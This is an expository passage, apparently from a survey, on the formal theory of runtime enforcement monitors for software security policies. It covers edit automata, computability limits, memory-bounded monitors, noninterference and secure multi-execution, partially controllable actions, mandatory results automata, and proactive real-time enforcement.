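The designer can state the permitted changes, the policy and the preferences separately, and change one without rebuilding the others. Taleb and colleagues implemented the pipeline in an event-processing system called BeepBeep. The monitor has to do more work while the program runs, because the number of candidates can grow quickly. If it may keep or drop each of n actions, there are up to 2ⁿ candidates.

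A monitor also has to choose a correction before it knows how the execution will continue. Suppose a customer in the market pays for one apple, browses and then pays for two, and the monitor should drop as few actions as possible. It should drop the payment for two if the customer then takes one apple, and the payment for one if the customer takes two. To be sure of choosing correctly, it has to hold both payments until the customer takes something.

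## How do computing power, memory and knowledge of the program change the answer?

The withhold-and-release automaton has unlimited memory, unlimited time for each decision, and no information about the program it watches. A real monitor may have only a few kilobytes of memory and a short deadline, but it may also have the program's code. Limits on memory and time shrink the set of policies a monitor can enforce, and access to the code can enlarge it.

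### Analysing, monitoring and rewriting

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares three ways of enforcing a policy: analysing the program before it runs, monitoring it while it runs, and rewriting it. It models a program as a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, which records its visible actions on a tape that the enforcement mechanism can read. The first entry on the tape is the program's code. The mechanism cannot see the program's input until the program reads it, so even with the code it cannot always predict how the program will run.

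A static analysis must determine in finite time, for every program, whether it satisfies the policy, so it can enforce exactly the decidable policies. "The program stops within 100 steps" is decidable, because a program can read at most 100 input symbols in 100 steps, and the analysis can simulate it on every input of that length. "The program eventually stops" is undecidable. An analysis could accept only programs that stop within 100 steps, but it would then reject programs that stop later.

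A monitor can enforce every decidable policy that some program satisfies, by analyzing each program when it loads and halting it if it violates the policy. A monitor can also enforce policies that no analysis can decide, such as a ban on writing to the boot sector of a disk. Predicting from the code whether an arbitrary program will ever do so would solve the halting problem, but a monitor only needs to check whether the next step is such a write. Hamlen and colleagues still see reasons to prefer static analysis where it works, since it doesn't slow the program down and it finds the problem before there is a half-finished computation to undo.

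A rewriter R takes any program M and produces a new program R(M) in finite time, under two conditions:

P(R(M))

P(M) ⇒ M ≈ R(M)

These are soundness and transparency applied to whole programs instead of single executions. M ≈ R(M) means that the two programs produce equivalent executions on every input.

An inlined monitor is one kind of rewriter, but rewriting can do more. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a directory containing a file whose existence is secret. A program satisfies the policy if it behaves as it would if the file were not there. Deciding this for an arbitrary program is as hard as deciding whether two programs are equivalent, and no algorithm can even guarantee that it will eventually report every violation. A rewriter can still enforce the policy by changing each request for a directory listing so that the result omits the secret file. This stops programs from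 reacting to the file without changing the behavior of programs that would have ignored it, so the rewriter doesn't need to determine whether the original program violated the policy.

A monitor could try to enforce the same policy by running two copies of the program, one with the file and one without, and comparing them. But equivalent executions may not match step by step, so the monitor might have to wait indefinitely for one copy to catch up.

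If an algorithm can decide whether two programs are equivalent, then for policies that test each execution separately, static analysis can enforce everything that rewriting can. The analysis rewrites the program and compares the result with the original. If they are equivalent, the original satisfies the policy, and if they are not, transparency implies that the original violates it.

### Why the rewritable policies match no standard class

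The arithmetic hierarchy ranks undecidable questions by how many alternating layers of "for all" and "there exists" it takes to state them. The coRE questions have the form "for all steps, nothing has gone wrong". The recursively enumerable (RE) questions have the form "there exists a step at which something happens". The Π₂ questions, such as "for every input, there exists a step at which the program stops", are one level up and include all RE and coRE questions.

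Hamlen and colleagues show that the set of rewritable policies is not equal to any class in this hierarchy. Their proof compares two policies and treats two programs as equivalent if they stop on the same inputs.

One policy requires a program to be equivalent to a universal program U, which takes any program and an input and simulates that program on that input. Deciding whether a program satisfies this policy is as hard as any problem in Π₂, but a rewriter can enforce it by ignoring the program it is given and returning U. The output always satisfies the policy, and any program that already satisfied it keeps its behavior because it was equivalent to U.

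The other policy requires a program to stop on at least one input. This is only an RE question, but no rewriter can enforce it. If a rewriter R existed, we could use it to decide whether any program M satisfies the policy:

1. Build a program M′ that reads a number i and an input σ, runs M on σ for i steps, and stops if M has stopped by then. Otherwise M′ loops forever.
2. Compute R(M′). It satisfies the policy, so it stops on some input. Find such an input by running R(M′) on all inputs for more and more steps. Call it (j, τ).
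3. Run M on τ for j steps. If M stops, it satisfies the policy.
4. If M has not stopped, M′ loops on (j, τ) but R(M′) stops there, so the two are not equivalent. By transparency, M′ violates the policy, which means that M never stops on any input.

No algorithm can decide this question for every program, so R cannot exist. Any class in the hierarchy that contains the policy about U also contains every RE question, including the policy that no rewriter can enforce.

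### Why monitors cannot enforce every coRE policy

Adding a computability requirement to Schneider's conditions gives the class of coRE policies. Hamlen and colleagues showed that this class is only an upper bound on what monitors can enforce.

A monitor's intervention may break the policy. For example, a monitor that can only end programs cannot enforce the rule that a program must never end, even though that rule is coRE.

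A monitor may also detect a violation too late. Suppose a service lends a resource to untrusted programs and cannot take it back. A program announces that it has finished by performing the action release, and the service then lends the resource to another program. The policy is that no program uses the resource after releasing it. We can test an execution for this in two ways:

- Reject it at release if the program could possibly use the resource later.
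- Reject it at the first use after release.

The test at release and the test at the first later use accept exactly the same programs. No algorithm can carry out the test at release, since it requires predicting the program's future. The test at the first later use is easy, but by then the service may have lent the resource to someone else. Schneider's conditions require only that some suitable test exists, so the policy qualifies as enforceable even if a monitor cannot prevent the harm.

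Hamlen and colleagues therefore propose that monitors can enforce the policies that are both coRE and rewritable. The rewriting conditions apply to the program and the monitor's interventions together, so they exclude policies that the monitor would have to break. The secret-file policy is rewritable but not coRE, so it is outside this class.

Hamlen's doctoral thesis also describes a rewriter for Microsoft's .NET platform that comes with a formal proof that its output satisfies the policy, so users no longer have to trust the rewriter itself.

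### What a monitor can enforce if it forgets the order of actions

Hamlen and colleagues limit what the monitor can compute. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, limits what it can store. His shallow-history automaton is a security automaton whose state is the set H of actions it has allowed so far. Whenever it allows an action a, the new state is

δ(H, a) = H ∪ {a}

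The automaton records which actions have occurred, but not their order or how often each occurred. A policy writer can choose only which actions the automaton allows in each state. If there are n possible actions, n bits of memory are enough.

This is sufficient for the Chinese Wall policy, which David Brewer and Michael Nash formulated in 1989 to prevent conflicts of interest. A consultant who has seen one company's files may not look at a competitor's. The policy sorts files by company and companies by conflict class, such as banks or oil companies. A consultant may open a file if one of these conditions holds:

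- The consultant has already opened a file from the same company.
- Every file the consultant has opened so far belongs to a company in a different conflict class.

The table follows a consultant who starts with Bank A.

| Attempted action | Files opened so far | Automaton's response |
|---|---|---|
| open Bank A's accounts | none | allows it |
| open an oil company's contracts | Bank A's accounts | allows it, because the conflict class is different |
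| open Bank A's loans | Bank A's accounts, the oil contracts | allows it, because the company is the same |
| open Bank B's accounts | Bank A's accounts and loans, the oil contracts | has no transition, so the monitor halts the program |

None of these decisions depends on the order of the earlier actions. Fong shows that the same is true of several other published policies. One of them treats a program that connects to the network as a browser, which can no longer read the user's files, and a program that reads the user's files as an editor, which can no longer connect to the network.

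Some policies depend on the order of past actions. Fong's example allows a program to perform a;b;c;d or b;a;d;c, or to stop partway through either. An automaton that records only which actions have occurred must allow c after a;b and d after b;a. Both openings put it in the same state, {a, b}, so it must allow both c and d after either one. It therefore accepts a;b;d;c, which violates the policy. An ordinary security automaton can enforce this policy by using different states for a;b and b;a.

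Letting the automaton delete actions from its set allows it to enforce more policies, but still not every safety property. With two actions, a and b, there are eight sequences of length three but only four possible sets. Suppose a policy allows a different number of further a's after each of the eight sequences. At least two of the sequences must lead to the same set, so the automaton cannot enforce different limits after them.

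Fong extended this method to other kinds of memory and ordered the resulting classes of policies by how much each kind of memory can distinguish, from monitors with no memory to monitors that store the full history. Stack inspection, which examines only the current chain of calls, is neither stronger nor weaker than shallow history. It can forbid b while a is running but allow it after a returns, which a shallow-history automaton cannot do. But it cannot forbid b forever once a has occurred, because the record of a disappears when a returns.

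These comparisons depend on what counts as an action. Fong points out that if each action carries its position in the sequence, a shallow-history automaton can enforce everything that a security automaton can, because the set of past actions it records then reveals their order.

### Monitors with a fixed amount of memory

Talhi, Tawbi and Debbabi studied bounded-history automata, in which the monitor's record of the past has a fixed maximum length. If there are finitely many actions, there are finitely many possible records, so the monitor cannot count without limit. It therefore cannot enforce the rule that a program may never perform more closes than opens. A monitor with 1,000 states must be in the same state after two different numbers of opens between 0 and 1,000, for example 300 and 700. Transparency requires it to allow 700 closes after 700 opens, so it also allows 700 closes after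 300 opens, which violates the rule.

Editing monitors need memory for the actions they hold back as well as for checking the policy. Beauquier, Cohen and Lanotte (2013) proved that edit automata with finitely many states can enforce only some of the regular properties, which are the properties that a finite-state machine can check.

Checking a policy can take less memory than enforcing it. Suppose a policy allows a program to do nothing, or to perform any sequence of sends and writes followed by a single commit. A machine can check whether a finite execution is valid with three states, one for the start, one for an unfinished sequence and one for after the commit, rejecting any other action. But if equivalence means equality, an enforcing monitor must hold back everything until the commit, since the program may stop before then, and must then output the whole sequence in its original order.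 There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of ten sends and writes, so a monitor with 1,000 states cannot distinguish them all. Any larger finite number of states is also too few once the sequences are long enough.

Beauquier and colleagues also give an algorithm that determines whether a finite edit automaton can enforce a given regular property and, if so, constructs the monitor. Its running time grows with the square of the number of states in the machine that describes the property.

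They also consider edit automata with a stack, an unlimited memory in which the monitor can access only the most recently stored item. If sends were the only action before the commit, a stack would be enough, because the monitor would only have to count them. But with both sends and writes, the monitor would get the actions back in reverse order.

### Using static analysis to help a monitor

On a nonuniform system, even a halting monitor can enforce some nonsafety properties, because it can rely on what the program will do next. Chabot, Khoury and Tawbi (2011), in *Extending the enforcement power of truncation monitors using static analysis*, obtain this information by analysing the program.

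The audit rule is not a safety property, so no halting monitor can enforce it on a uniform system. But suppose analysis shows that a particular program always starts with one of two commands, backup or chat. After backup, it copies a finite number of files, performs an audit and stops. After chat, it exchanges messages forever and never performs an audit. A halting monitor can enforce the rule on this program by allowing backup and halting at chat, before any action takes place. Every output is then valid, and every valid execution passes through unchanged.

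If the program has a third command, sync, which leads to an audit only if a remote server sends a certain reply, the monitor cannot enforce the rule. If the monitor allows sync, the audit may never happen, and halting the program later would still leave an output without an audit. If it halts the program at sync, it may cut off a valid execution. Knowledge of the program helps only if the monitor can use it to determine the outcome before it has to decide whether to allow an action.

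*Generating In-Line Monitors for Rabin Automata* (2009), an earlier paper by the same researchers, deals with policies written as Rabin automata. These finite-state machines accept or reject an infinite execution based on which states it visits infinitely often, so they can express rules such as "always eventually log out".

No analysis can describe the possible executions of every program exactly. Including executions that the program cannot produce preserves soundness, because any monitor that works for the larger set also works for the program. However, a monitor may exist for the program even when none exists for the larger set. If the analysis misses an execution, the monitor may let a violation through.

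Knowledge of the program can also reduce the delays a monitor causes. *Predictive runtime enforcement* describes monitors that use this knowledge to output some actions immediately, instead of delaying them until more arrive or blocking them permanently. In the audit example, an edit automaton without this knowledge would have to withhold all the copying until the audit. If analysis has shown that an audit always follows backup, the automaton can release each action immediately.

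### Policies that compare executions

A monitor that watches one execution cannot enforce a policy that depends on several, even with unlimited memory. Clarkson and Schneider formalized such policies by treating a property as a set of executions and defining a hyperproperty as a set of properties. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all its executions is a member of the hyperproperty. A hyperproperty is what Schneider had called a policy in 2000.

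The main example is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs have no influence on public outputs. For a deterministic program with possible executions Σ, it says that

∀σ, τ ∈ Σ: in(σ) = in(τ) ⇒ out(σ) = out(τ)

where in and out give the public inputs and public outputs of an execution.

Clarkson and Schneider extended safety and liveness to hyperproperties and proved that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty. Any violation of a safety hyperproperty is evident in a finite set of finite execution prefixes, and neither extending those prefixes nor adding more executions can repair it. Noninterference for deterministic programs is an example, because two executions with the same public inputs and different public outputs prove a leak.

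Three programs that read a secret bit and print a public one show why a monitor cannot enforce noninterference exactly:

| Program | Prints if the secret is 0 | Prints if the secret is 1 | Leaks the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | no |
| B | 0 | 0 | no |
| C | 1 | 0 | yes |

Suppose a monitor sees the secret and the output of a single run but not the program's code. If the secret is 0 and the program prints 1, the program may be A, so transparency requires the monitor to let the output through. If the secret is 1 and the program prints 0, the program may be B, so the monitor must let that output through too. These are the two possible runs of C, so a monitor that is transparent for A and B lets C reveal its secret.

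### Running several copies of the program

Devriese and Piessens, in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (2010), get around this limit by running the program once for each security level. With two levels, public and secret, the method works as follows:

1. The public copy receives the real public inputs and a fixed default value in place of each secret input.
2. The secret copy receives all the real inputs.
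3. The public copy produces the public outputs, and the secret copy produces the secret outputs. The system discards all other outputs.

The table shows what happens to program C when the default value is 0.

| Real secret | Secret given to the public copy | Public copy prints | Secret copy tries to print | Public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 (discarded) | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 (discarded) | 1 |

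The public output is 1 in both cases, so it reveals nothing about the secret. Replacing the secret with a default does not change the outputs of A and B, because neither program's public output depends on the secret. *Secure Multi-Execution through Static Program Transformation*, by Barthe, Crespo and colleagues, describes secure multi-execution as sound for all programs and precise for programs that are already noninterfering. Its method achieves the same effect by transforming the program in advance, which makes secure multi-execution a form of rewriting.

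As with the secret file, the mechanism never determines whether the program leaks. It does not compare the copies, so it avoids the unlimited wait that prevents a monitor from checking two runs against each other.

The method must run another copy of the program for each security level. If the secret copy runs first and loops forever, the public output never appears, and its absence reveals something about the secret. Running the public copy first avoids this.

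Strict noninterference is also unsuitable for programs that must reveal something about a secret. A login program has to tell the user whether a password was correct, but under secure multi-execution its public copy would compare the user's guess with the default value. *Secure multi-execution* (2016) develops a version that allows declassification, the deliberate release of some secret information.

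Other information-flow policies require different arrangements of the program's copies. Ngo and Massacci's *Programmable enforcement framework of information flow policies* lets a policy writer supply small programs that control the parallel runs. Besides noninterference, the framework covers non-deducibility, which requires that someone who sees only public information can never rule out any secret input.

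*Runtime Enforcement of Security Policies on Black Box Reactive Programs* (Ngo, Massacci and colleagues, 2015) considers more generally what a mechanism can enforce if it cannot read the code but can run extra copies on other inputs. A reactive program repeatedly receives an input and responds to it. In his doctoral thesis, Ngo requires the program to finish processing each input before it handles the next. If the program always finishes, the mechanism can enforce every safety hyperproperty that is non-empty, meaning that at least one program satisfies it, and that meets a further condition called testability. Extra copies help because they can produce the finite set of runs that reveals a violation.

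If the program may loop forever on some input, the thesis gives a different class of enforceable policies, defined by how they treat termination. A mechanism waiting for a copy to respond cannot determine from the outside whether the copy is slow or will never finish.

Access to the code could sometimes settle that question in advance. In *Gray-box runtime enforcement of hyperproperties*, Hsu, Oliveira da Costa and colleagues (2025) compare black-box, gray-box and white-box enforcement, in which the mechanism has no, partial or full knowledge of the system.

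## What if some events cannot be blocked or delayed?

An edit automaton can drop any action, insert any action and hold an action back indefinitely. Few real monitors have that much control. For example, a monitor on a company's document server may be notified that an administrator has given an employee a new role. It cannot prevent the change and can only take the new role into account when the employee next requests a document. Clock ticks, hardware faults and incoming messages are also outside a monitor's control.

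### Controllable and observable actions

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) extends Schneider's model of a halting monitor by dividing a system's actions into controllable actions, which the monitor can prevent, and only-observable actions, which it cannot. If a controllable action would break the policy, the monitor ends the program before the action happens. In another version of the model, the monitor refuses only that action, and the program may try a different one. If an only-observable action breaks the policy, the monitor detects the violation but can do nothing about it.

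They also specify the set U of possible executions. In their examples, U consists of the infinite executions with infinitely many clock ticks and the finite prefixes of those executions, because time does not stop.

The definition of safety then needs one more condition. A property P is (U, O)-safety if, for every execution σ in U that breaks P, there is a finite prefix σ′ of σ such that

1. σ′ does not end in an action from O, and
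2. no continuation of σ′ in U satisfies P.

Ordinary safety requires only the second condition. If the monitor can control every action and every execution is possible, the two definitions coincide.

Basin and colleagues illustrate the difference with two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units.
- The system must deliver within three time units of every request, unless it stops first.

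The actions fail and tick are only observable, while login, request and deliver are controllable. Both rules are safety properties in the ordinary sense, but a monitor can enforce only the login rule.

| Execution so far | Next action | Effect | Can the monitor prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| fail;tick | login | breaks the login rule | yes |
| request;tick;tick;tick | deliver | satisfies the delivery rule | no need |
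| request;tick;tick;tick | tick | breaks the delivery rule | no |

After the third tick, the delivery rule still holds, and the delivery may come before the fourth, so a transparent monitor must leave the program alone. The next action it sees may be the fourth tick, and by then the rule is broken. Every shorter prefix of that execution can still be extended to satisfy the rule, but the whole execution cannot. Because the whole execution ends in a tick, the delivery rule is not (U, O)-safety. This is why Schneider's limit on waiting time has no halting monitor.

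A monitor could still prevent late deliveries by refusing every request, since request is controllable. It would then be sound for the delivery rule, but it would also refuse requests that the system would have met on time.

### Exact conditions for enforcement

Schneider proved only that safety is necessary. Basin and colleagues give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. Provided that an algorithm can recognise the finite executions in U, a halting monitor can enforce P exactly if and only if

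1. P is (U, O)-safety,
2. an algorithm decides whether a finite execution is a prefix of some execution in U that satisfies P, and
3. the empty execution satisfies P.

To enforce such a property, the monitor runs the algorithm from the second condition before each controllable action. If adding that action would leave an execution that can no longer become valid, the monitor ends the program. An only-observable action can never cause the test to fail, because (U, O)-safety guarantees that such an action never turns an execution that could still become valid into one that can't. Conversely, a monitor can stop only controllable actions, so an enforceable property must be (U, O)-safety.

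Moving a single action from one class to the other can make a policy unenforceable. Basin and colleagues consider a system in which every command c has an undo command c⁻¹. After a failure, the system must undo its commands in reverse order before it continues. If the monitor can prevent failures, it can enforce this rule by ending the program at the first step out of order. If it can only observe them, it fails on

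c1; c2; fail; c2⁻¹; fail

because the second failure comes before the system has undone c1, and the rule allows no failures during recovery. To make the rule enforceable, its author would have to specify what the system should do after such a failure.

### How hard is it to check a policy?

Whether a policy is enforceable can depend on details like these, so a program that checks enforceability would help. Basin and colleagues worked out how computationally hard this check is for several ways of writing a policy.

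| Policy written as | Difficulty of checking enforceability |
|---|---|
| Pushdown automaton (a finite-state machine with a stack) | undecidable |
| Finite-state automaton | PSPACE-complete |
| Formula in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually" | PSPACE-complete |
| Formula in a metric version of that logic, which can also state time limits | EXPSPACE-complete |

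PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and all known algorithms for them take exponential time in the worst case. EXPSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that can be solved with exponential memory. Time limits make the check harder because it translates the formula into one that counts individual ticks, which can be much longer than the original. For example, a limit of a million time units takes only seven digits to write, but the translated formula has to count every tick.

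These are worst cases. If the policy is a deterministic finite-state automaton, the check is only a search for a reachable state in which an only-observable action leads to rejection. In the automaton for the delivery rule, this is the state after the third tick. When a policy passes the check, the same construction produces a monitor for it.

### Actions that a monitor can stop but not perform

A monitor's ability to prevent an action is separate from its ability to perform it, so Khoury and Hallé (2018) sort actions into four classes in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*.

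| Class | Can the monitor prevent it? | Can the monitor insert it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | yes | yes | opening a file |
| Suppressible | yes | no | decrypting a file |
| Insertable | no | yes | a delay before the system processes a request |
| Observable | no | no | a clock tick |

Their definition of "controllable" is narrower than that of Basin and colleagues, who use the word for every action a monitor can prevent. In these terms, edit automata assume that every action belongs to the first class, while Schneider's theory assumes that the monitor can prevent every action but insert none.

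To hold an action back and release it later, a monitor must be able to both suppress and insert it. For example, if only the program holds the key that decrypts a file, the monitor can block the decryption but cannot carry it out later. When Khoury and Hallé generalise renewal properties to partial control, they therefore require the monitor to be able to both prevent and insert the actions it withholds.

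Khoury and Hallé classify sending an email as suppressible because they require only that the monitor can block it. Ligatti and colleagues had called it unsuppressible because a monitor cannot fake the reply. A model in which executions contain only actions, not their results, cannot distinguish blocking the email from faking its reply.

### Monitors that must return a result

Ligatti and Reddy (2010), in *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results*, introduced a model that includes results. Their monitors, called mandatory results automata, sit between an untrusted program and the system that carries out its actions. The model assumes that every action is synchronous, which means that the program waits for the result of one action before it attempts the next. An execution can contain four kinds of event, where i marks what the monitor receives and o marks what it sends:

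- aᵢ: the program asks the monitor for action a.
- aₒ: the monitor has the system perform a.
- rᵢ: the system returns result r to the monitor.
- rₒ: the monitor returns result r to the program.

The automaton has a transition function

δ: Q × E → Q × E

where Q is its set of states and E contains all actions and results. For each event it receives, it moves to a new state and sends exactly one event.

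One of Ligatti and Reddy's examples hides certain files from a program that lists a directory:

lsᵢ; lsₒ; {foo.txt, .hidden}ᵢ; {foo.txt}ₒ

The monitor forwards the request, receives the full listing and returns a shorter one. An edit automaton cannot do this, because its executions contain no listings. In another example, when a program asks to shut the machine down, the monitor first has the system display a confirmation window, and performs the shutdown only if the result is OK. If the user cancels, the monitor returns an empty result to the program.

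### Which withholding tricks survive?

A mandatory results automaton can still withhold an action if it can work out what result the program expects. Take the two-part message, and suppose that each part is a write whose result is always ok. The monitor can withhold the first part as follows:

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| aᵢ | The program attempts the first part. |
| okₒ | The monitor reports success without performing it. |
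| aᵢ | The program attempts the second part. |
| aₒ | The monitor performs the first part. |
| okᵢ | The system reports success. |
| aₒ | The monitor performs the second part. |
| okᵢ | The system reports success. |
| okₒ | The monitor passes this result to the program. |

If the program stops after the first part, nothing has happened outside the monitor.

The method fails when the program needs a result that only the action itself can produce. Suppose that a program may read a customer's record only if the customer later signs a consent form, and that the monitor cannot sign for the customer. A mandatory results automaton has these options when the program asks for the record:

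- It performs the read. If the customer then refuses to sign, the rule is broken.
- It returns an invented record. A program that would have obtained the signature now works with false data, so a valid execution has changed its meaning.
- It returns nothing. The program waits forever and never reaches the form.

The monitor has no choice that is both sound and transparent. An edit automaton avoids the problem only because it can postpone its decision for any number of actions. Ligatti and Reddy call this ability "normally unrealistic". They place their monitors between truncation automata, which cannot transform actions or results, and edit automata.

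The assumption that all actions are synchronous is too strict for programs that issue some actions without waiting for a result. Ligatti raises the possibility of a model that allows both synchronous and asynchronous actions. The monitor would have to know when the program is waiting and which action's result it is waiting for, perhaps from an analysis of the program's code, and he expects that this could get complicated.

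### What a mandatory results automaton can enforce

Policies in this model are predicates on executions that contain all four kinds of event, so a policy can specify how the monitor must respond to each request. The policy for hidden files, for instance, requires the monitor to answer every listing with a filtered one. Transparency therefore becomes part of the policy, and Ligatti and Reddy need only two requirements for a monitor M:

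- **Sound:** if M produces an execution x, then P(x).
- **Complete:** if P(x), then M produces x when it receives the inputs in x.

They call a monitor precise if it is both, which differs from the meaning of "precise enforcement" for edit automata.

A monitor can soundly enforce a policy if it always has an acceptable response, whatever arrives. More exactly, there must be a recursively enumerable set R of finite executions that contains the empty one and has these properties:

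1. If x is in R and an event e arrives, then either x;eᵢ is valid, so that the monitor may stop there, or some output e′ makes x;eᵢ;e′ₒ valid and keeps it in R.
2. Every infinite execution that breaks the policy has a prefix outside R, at a point where the monitor is about to receive an event.

Precise enforcement requires much more of the policy. After each event that follows a valid execution, the policy must either require the monitor to stop or allow exactly one output. A deterministic monitor always gives the same response in the same situation, so if the policy accepts two responses, the monitor never produces one of them and is not complete. *Modeling runtime enforcement with mandatory results automata* (Dolzhenko, Ligatti and Reddy, 2015) extends the analysis to nondeterministic monitors, which can have several possible responses.

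These monitors can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. The hidden-file policy is one, since the invalid execution lsᵢ can be extended to the valid execution lsᵢ;lsₒ. The monitor can enforce it because it makes the repair itself in its next step, whereas a halting monitor has to rely on the program for repairs. *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy 2009), the master's thesis that introduced the model, shows that such monitors can enforce all safety policies and some others, including some nontrivial liveness policies.

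### Enforcing rules about inputs

In Ligatti and Reddy's model, the program starts every exchange, whereas a server also receives messages whose timing and content the sender determines. One solution is to attach a second monitor to the sender, but this is often impossible. Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2023), in *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties*, use a single monitor at the server and work out how it can handle messages in both directions. They distinguish what the monitor does from the effect an outsider can see.

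| Effect seen from outside | For an output | For an input |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled: the server could do it, but it no longer occurs | suppress the message | hide the port on which the server is listening |
| Adapted: it occurs with other contents or on another port | replace the message on its way out | replace the message on its way in |
| Enabled: it occurs although the server could not do it | insert a message | accept the message and suppress it |

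Hiding a port can leave the server waiting forever, so the monitor may also have to insert a default input.

One example is a server that must answer each request before accepting another on the same port, and must answer it only once. It then logs the exchange. One faulty server sometimes sends its answer twice, and the monitor suppresses the extra copy. Another needs a startup message before its first request, so it accepts two inputs in a row. After the startup message, the monitor hides the port from clients. The server is then waiting for a request that no client can send, so the monitor gives it a default one. The server's answer goes to the client that sent the startup message. This satisfies the rule, but the answer may be useless to that client.

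Aceto and colleagues prove that monitors that only disable actions, with default inputs where necessary, can enforce every property in a logic called sHML, and they give an algorithm that turns a formula into a monitor. Their 2018 article, *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions*, has a similar result for monitors that suppress actions without treating inputs separately. sHML describes safety properties, and its formulas cannot restrict the values that an input carries, so the theorem does not cover a rule such as "the server never receives a negative number". The monitor can close the port, but it cannot control which number a sender sends through an open port.

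### Systems that react at every tick

Many controllers for pumps, engines and medical devices work in a fixed cycle. At each tick they read their sensors, compute their outputs and set them. A monitor on such a controller cannot withhold an output, because a valve, for example, needs a setting at every tick. Halting the program doesn't help either, because the valve stays open or closed after the program stops. The monitor can only replace a bad output with a better one in the same tick.

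Srinivas Pinisetty and colleagues have studied monitors that intervene twice in each cycle, on the inputs before the controller reads them and on the outputs before they take effect. Changing an input can protect the controller from an impossible sensor reading, but it does not change the physical world.

Consider a pedestrian crossing over a railway line. At each tick, the inputs show whether a train is passing and whether somebody has pressed the button, and the output is either walk or wait. There are two rules:

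- The signal never shows walk while a train is passing.
- After somebody presses the button, the signal shows walk at that tick or the next.

A monitor can enforce either rule alone by always showing wait or always showing walk. To check whether it can enforce both, we track whether a pedestrian is still waiting from the previous tick.

| State | Worst input | If the output is walk | If the output is wait |
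|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waiting | train | breaks the train rule | breaks the pedestrian rule |
| Nobody waiting | train and button | breaks the train rule | leads to "pedestrian waiting" |

In the state "pedestrian waiting", a train makes a violation unavoidable, so we mark that state as lost. In the state "nobody waiting", the worst input forces either a violation or a move to the lost state, so this state is lost too. The system starts in this state, so no monitor can enforce the two rules together.

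The same procedure works for any finite set of states. We first mark each state in which, for some input, every output breaks a rule. We then mark each state in which, for some input, every output either breaks a rule or leads to a marked state, and repeat this step until nothing changes. If the starting state is unmarked, a monitor can enforce the rules by never letting the system enter a marked state. The monitor may have to replace an output that breaks no rule yet, because a later input could make a violation unavoidable. Shields around learned controllers rely on this kind of calculation.

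Knowing how the environment behaves can help. If no train ever takes more than one tick to pass, the monitor can satisfy both rules by showing wait while the train passes and walk at the next tick.

Checking such properties can be harder than checking the policies of a halting monitor. Basin and colleagues cite a definition of safety by Ehlers and Finkbeiner that separates inputs from outputs. Checking whether a policy meets this definition is EXPTIME-complete for policies written as automata, so it provably needs exponential time in the worst case. For formulas in linear temporal logic, the check is 2EXPTIME-complete, and the time can be doubly exponential.

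*Runtime Enforcement for Control System Security* (2020) applies enforcement to networks of industrial controllers, some of which an attacker may have taken over. It uses a restricted class of edit automata and gives an algorithm for constructing them.

### Releasing actions before they are valid

If a system can tolerate some delay, a monitor may still be able to shorten it. In *Predictive runtime enforcement*, the monitor knows the set Σ of complete executions that the program can produce. It may release everything up to σ as soon as

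∀τ ∈ Σ with σ ≼ τ: ∃σ′: σ ≼ σ′ ≼ τ ∧ P(σ′)

where σ and σ′ are finite. In words, every way in which the program can continue passes through a valid execution. If the monitor knows nothing about the program, σ itself may be the complete execution, so the condition requires σ to be valid. The monitor then behaves like the ordinary withholding automaton.

Suppose a program must close every file it opens. An analysis shows that when it opens a file for reading, it always reads once and then closes the file. When it opens a file for writing, it may crash before closing the file.

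| Attempted action | Ordinary withholding monitor | Predictive monitor |
|---|---|---|
| open for reading | holds it | releases it |
| read | holds it | releases it |
| close | releases all three | releases it |
| open for writing | holds it | holds it |
| write | holds it | holds it |
| close | releases all three | releases all three |

Prediction saves time, and for the read it also keeps the program from getting stuck. A real program would wait for the file's contents, so under the ordinary monitor it would never reach the close.

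The predictive monitor's output breaks the rule from the open until the close, and the close has to come from the program. If the analysis missed a way for the program to stop after the read, the violation is permanent.

### Making things happen before a deadline

A halting monitor cannot enforce the delivery rule because stopping the program's actions cannot cause a delivery. If the monitor could make the delivery itself, it could wait until the last moment and act then, but it would have to act without any action by the program. Edit automata and mandatory results automata act only in response to an event, so they cannot act if the program does nothing.

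Hublet, Lima and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, call such monitors proactive. A system reports its events to the enforcer together with the time, and the enforcer can respond in two ways:

- A reactive command follows a report. It can suppress some of the reported events and cause others.
- A proactive command follows a clock tick and can cause events even if the system has reported nothing.

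The possible commands depend on the system. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) specifies whether each kind of event is observable, causable or suppressable. An enforcer that can suppress a company's use of personal data can enforce a rule restricting that use, but to enforce a rule that the company must do something by a deadline, it needs an event it can cause.

Hublet and colleagues write policies in metric first-order temporal logic. "Metric" means that its operators can carry time limits, and "first-order" means that formulas can refer to data such as customers and amounts. For example, a rule that a company must delete a customer's data within 30 days of a request is

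□ ∀c. (request(c) → ◇[0,30] delete(c))

where □ means "at all times" and ◇[0,30] means "at some point in the next 30 days". Suppose that the enforcer can cause delete, and that the system handles one of two requests itself:

| Day | Event from the system | Command from the enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | request(Ann) | none |
| 12 | request(Ben) | none |
| 20 | delete(Ben) | none |
| 30 | none | cause delete(Ann) |

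The enforcer must remember every open request, and it leaves the company free to meet each deadline in its own way.

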